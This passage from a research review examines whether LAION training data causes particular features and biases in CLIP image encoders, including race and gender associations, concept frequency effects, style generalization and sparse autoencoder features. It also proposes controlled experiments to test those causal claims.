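Connecting the face results to the dataset would also require evidence that LAION-2B associates Black men with crime more often than LAION-400M does. The count of hateful captions doesn't provide this evidence, because the classifier processed only the text and had no information about who was in the picture.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found 200 million people large enough to label in the images and used trained classifiers to estimate the gender and race that a viewer would perceive. Among images with one of 63 crime-related words in the caption, the share showing Black people was 51% higher than in the dataset as a whole. The share was 206% higher for people perceived as Middle Eastern, 57% higher for men, and 22% lower for white people. The same counts for LAION-2B would show whether the association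 is stronger in the larger dataset.

They also tested whether associations in the data predict those in the models, using gender and words for social roles such as "sailor". For each word $c$, they took the captions containing it and calculated what share of the images showed women, leaving out images that showed both men and women. They then measured the model's association with

$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean similarity to images of women} - \text{mean similarity to images of men}}{\text{standard deviation over all the images}}$$

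If "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.24 to pictures of women and 0.22 to pictures of men, with a standard deviation of 0.02, then $d = (0.24 - 0.22)/0.02 = 1$. For a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a straight line based on the share of women explained 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation in $d$ across 2,261 words, depending on the photo collection.

This relationship is strong and covers far more words than the face audit, but it is weaker evidence that LAION-400M in particular caused the bias. Nurses are more often women in most collections of web pictures, so a model trained on a different collection might match LAION-400M's proportions almost as well. The result was similar for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on parts of LAION-5B, with 63% explained. Repeating the calculation for OpenAI's encoder would show how much of the relationship is specific to LAION's data. Girrbach and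 colleagues note that testing some of the remaining explanations would require training CLIP from scratch. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few captions contained the relevant words alongside people who weren't white, so the "criminal" result has still not been traced to the data in this way.

They also trained sparse autoencoders, but on text embeddings of machine-written descriptions of the people. The resulting features summarise the dataset's contents and don't describe a CLIP-style image encoder.

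Comparisons of many released models also suggest that training data affects what the encoders represent. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on 131 CLIP models. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues found in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) that dataset size predicts how closely a model's judgements of faces resemble people's. Both findings are correlations across models that other groups trained for their own purposes, so they have the same weaknesses as the face audit, on a larger scale.

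### How often a concept appears

The same method works for objects. Udandarao and colleagues (2024) counted the pictures of each concept in the training data, compared the counts with zero-shot accuracy, and found that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the count. If a tenfold increase in pictures adds 10 points of accuracy, going from 1,000 pictures to 10,000 adds as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Rare concepts would then need many more examples to catch up with common ones.

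Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models repeatedly, each time adding more pictures of 15 test classes in one style, such as sketches of lions, while keeping the total size of the dataset fixed. For most styles, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the number of added pictures. Only quickdraw, a set of crude doodles, showed a logarithmic rise. The logarithmic rule may therefore not hold when the model has already learned to recognize the class from other kinds of pictures, though the range of counts was also much smaller than in a web dataset.

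Neither result measures features directly, because zero-shot accuracy also depends on the text encoder. Researchers could study how frequency relates to features by training a dictionary for each encoder on the same balanced set of images, with equal numbers of yaks and dogs. Differences between encoders would then be harder to attribute to the dictionaries' training images.

### Changing the mixture of styles

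Kempf and colleagues also provide a controlled experiment that uses sparse autoencoders. They wanted to know whether CLIP can recognise, say, a sketch of a lion if it has only seen lions in other styles. They mixed photographs with pictures from DomainNet, which covers 345 classes in several styles, and kept the training sets at comparable sizes. In their main experiment, with a convolutional image encoder, accuracy on sketches of the 15 test classes was as follows:

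| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| All other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| All other styles, and sketches of the other 330 classes | 28.1% |
| All other styles, and sketches of all classes | 44.3% |

Training on paintings and clip art improved the model's accuracy on sketches. Surprisingly, adding sketches of other classes didn't improve it further. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes that appeared as sketches in training. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of things that weren't among the possible answers, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%.

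For the dictionary experiment, they used models trained on CC12M and DomainNet. They trained sparse autoencoders with 4,096 features on the final image embeddings, and for each class measured how many of the most important features two styles shared. The accuracy gains in the table come from subtracting their published results for models with the same base dataset:

| Change from photographs only | Test style | Gain in accuracy | Gain in shared features |
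|---|---|---|---|
| Other styles added | Clip art | 6.5 points | 7.1 points |
| Other styles added | Sketches | 2.9 points | 4.1 points |
| Other styles added, and the test style for other classes | Clip art | 9.1 points | 6.9 points |
| Other styles added, and the test style for other classes | Sketches | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |

Claims about LAION-2B lack this kind of evidence, in which the experimenters chose the data and then measured the features. The design also avoids having to match features between encoders, since it compares two styles within each encoder. But the gains are small, and retraining a dictionary with another seed can change an overlap. Kempf and colleagues chose the CC12M models because dictionaries for their main models, which were trained on ImageNet-Captions, had poor features. The result concerns the average overlap, so we can't use it to determine where any single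 feature came from.

In another experiment, they changed only the captions. Originally, half the captions for DomainNet pictures named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion", and the embeddings of quickdraw doodles formed a separate group. When every caption used a neutral word such as "image", that separation largely disappeared. So mentioning a property in captions can change how the encoder arranges its embeddings, even when the pictures stay the same. But accuracy on unseen quickdraw classes fell from 1.7% to 0.7%, and doodles still shared fewer neurons with the other styles inside the network.

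According to a summary by Kempf and colleagues, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) removed everything except natural photographs from LAION training data, and CLIP's ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of images fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet. In a separate study on the subset LAION-200M, removing near-copies of test images had only a small effect. Diverse styles in the training data seem to matter more than near-copies, which is another reason not to attribute a feature to the LAION images that activate it most strongly.

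### Borders, compression artefacts, text and nudity

Four groups of features reported in LAION-2B encoders match kinds of images the dataset is known to contain in large numbers: product photos with plain borders, small and compressed pictures, images full of text, and images flagged as sexual, of which there are tens of millions. The case that the dataset caused the features is much stronger for text than for the other three.

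The retraining experiments on text in images used LAION-2B and showed that the choice of training pairs can strengthen or weaken a model's ability to read, but they didn't examine features. A direct test would be to train dictionaries on the encoder trained on images without text and on a matched encoder whose training images included text, then count the features in each that respond to writing. If the first encoder had far fewer, that would be good evidence that training pairs with text in the image produce these features.

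None of the experiments above varied borders, compression or nudity. Border features may not depend on the training data, since a white frame changes every patch along the edge of a picture and might stand out in any encoder, even an untrained one. Running the same dictionary method on an encoder with random weights would test this. If border features appeared there too, finding them in a trained encoder would not be evidence that it had learned anything from LAION-2B.

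Compressed pictures are common on the web, so OpenAI's encoder may well have similar features. In LAION-2B, heavily compressed pictures may tend to have different captions from clean ones, which would make artefacts useful for matching images to captions. To test this, one could train an encoder on the same images re-saved at randomly chosen qualities, which would keep the artefacts but weaken their connection to the captions. Adding borders at random would weaken the connection between borders and captions in the same way. If the features became weaker, the original encoder probably learned them because they helped match images to captions.

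LAION's published nudity scores make it easy to choose which pairs to remove. The control encoder's dataset should lose the same number of random pairs, so that both encoders train on equally large datasets. The nudity feature might still appear, because the detector misses some images and an encoder can learn about bare skin from beach photos, medical pictures and paintings. If it does, the encoder didn't need the flagged images to learn it, though they may still have contributed to the original feature.
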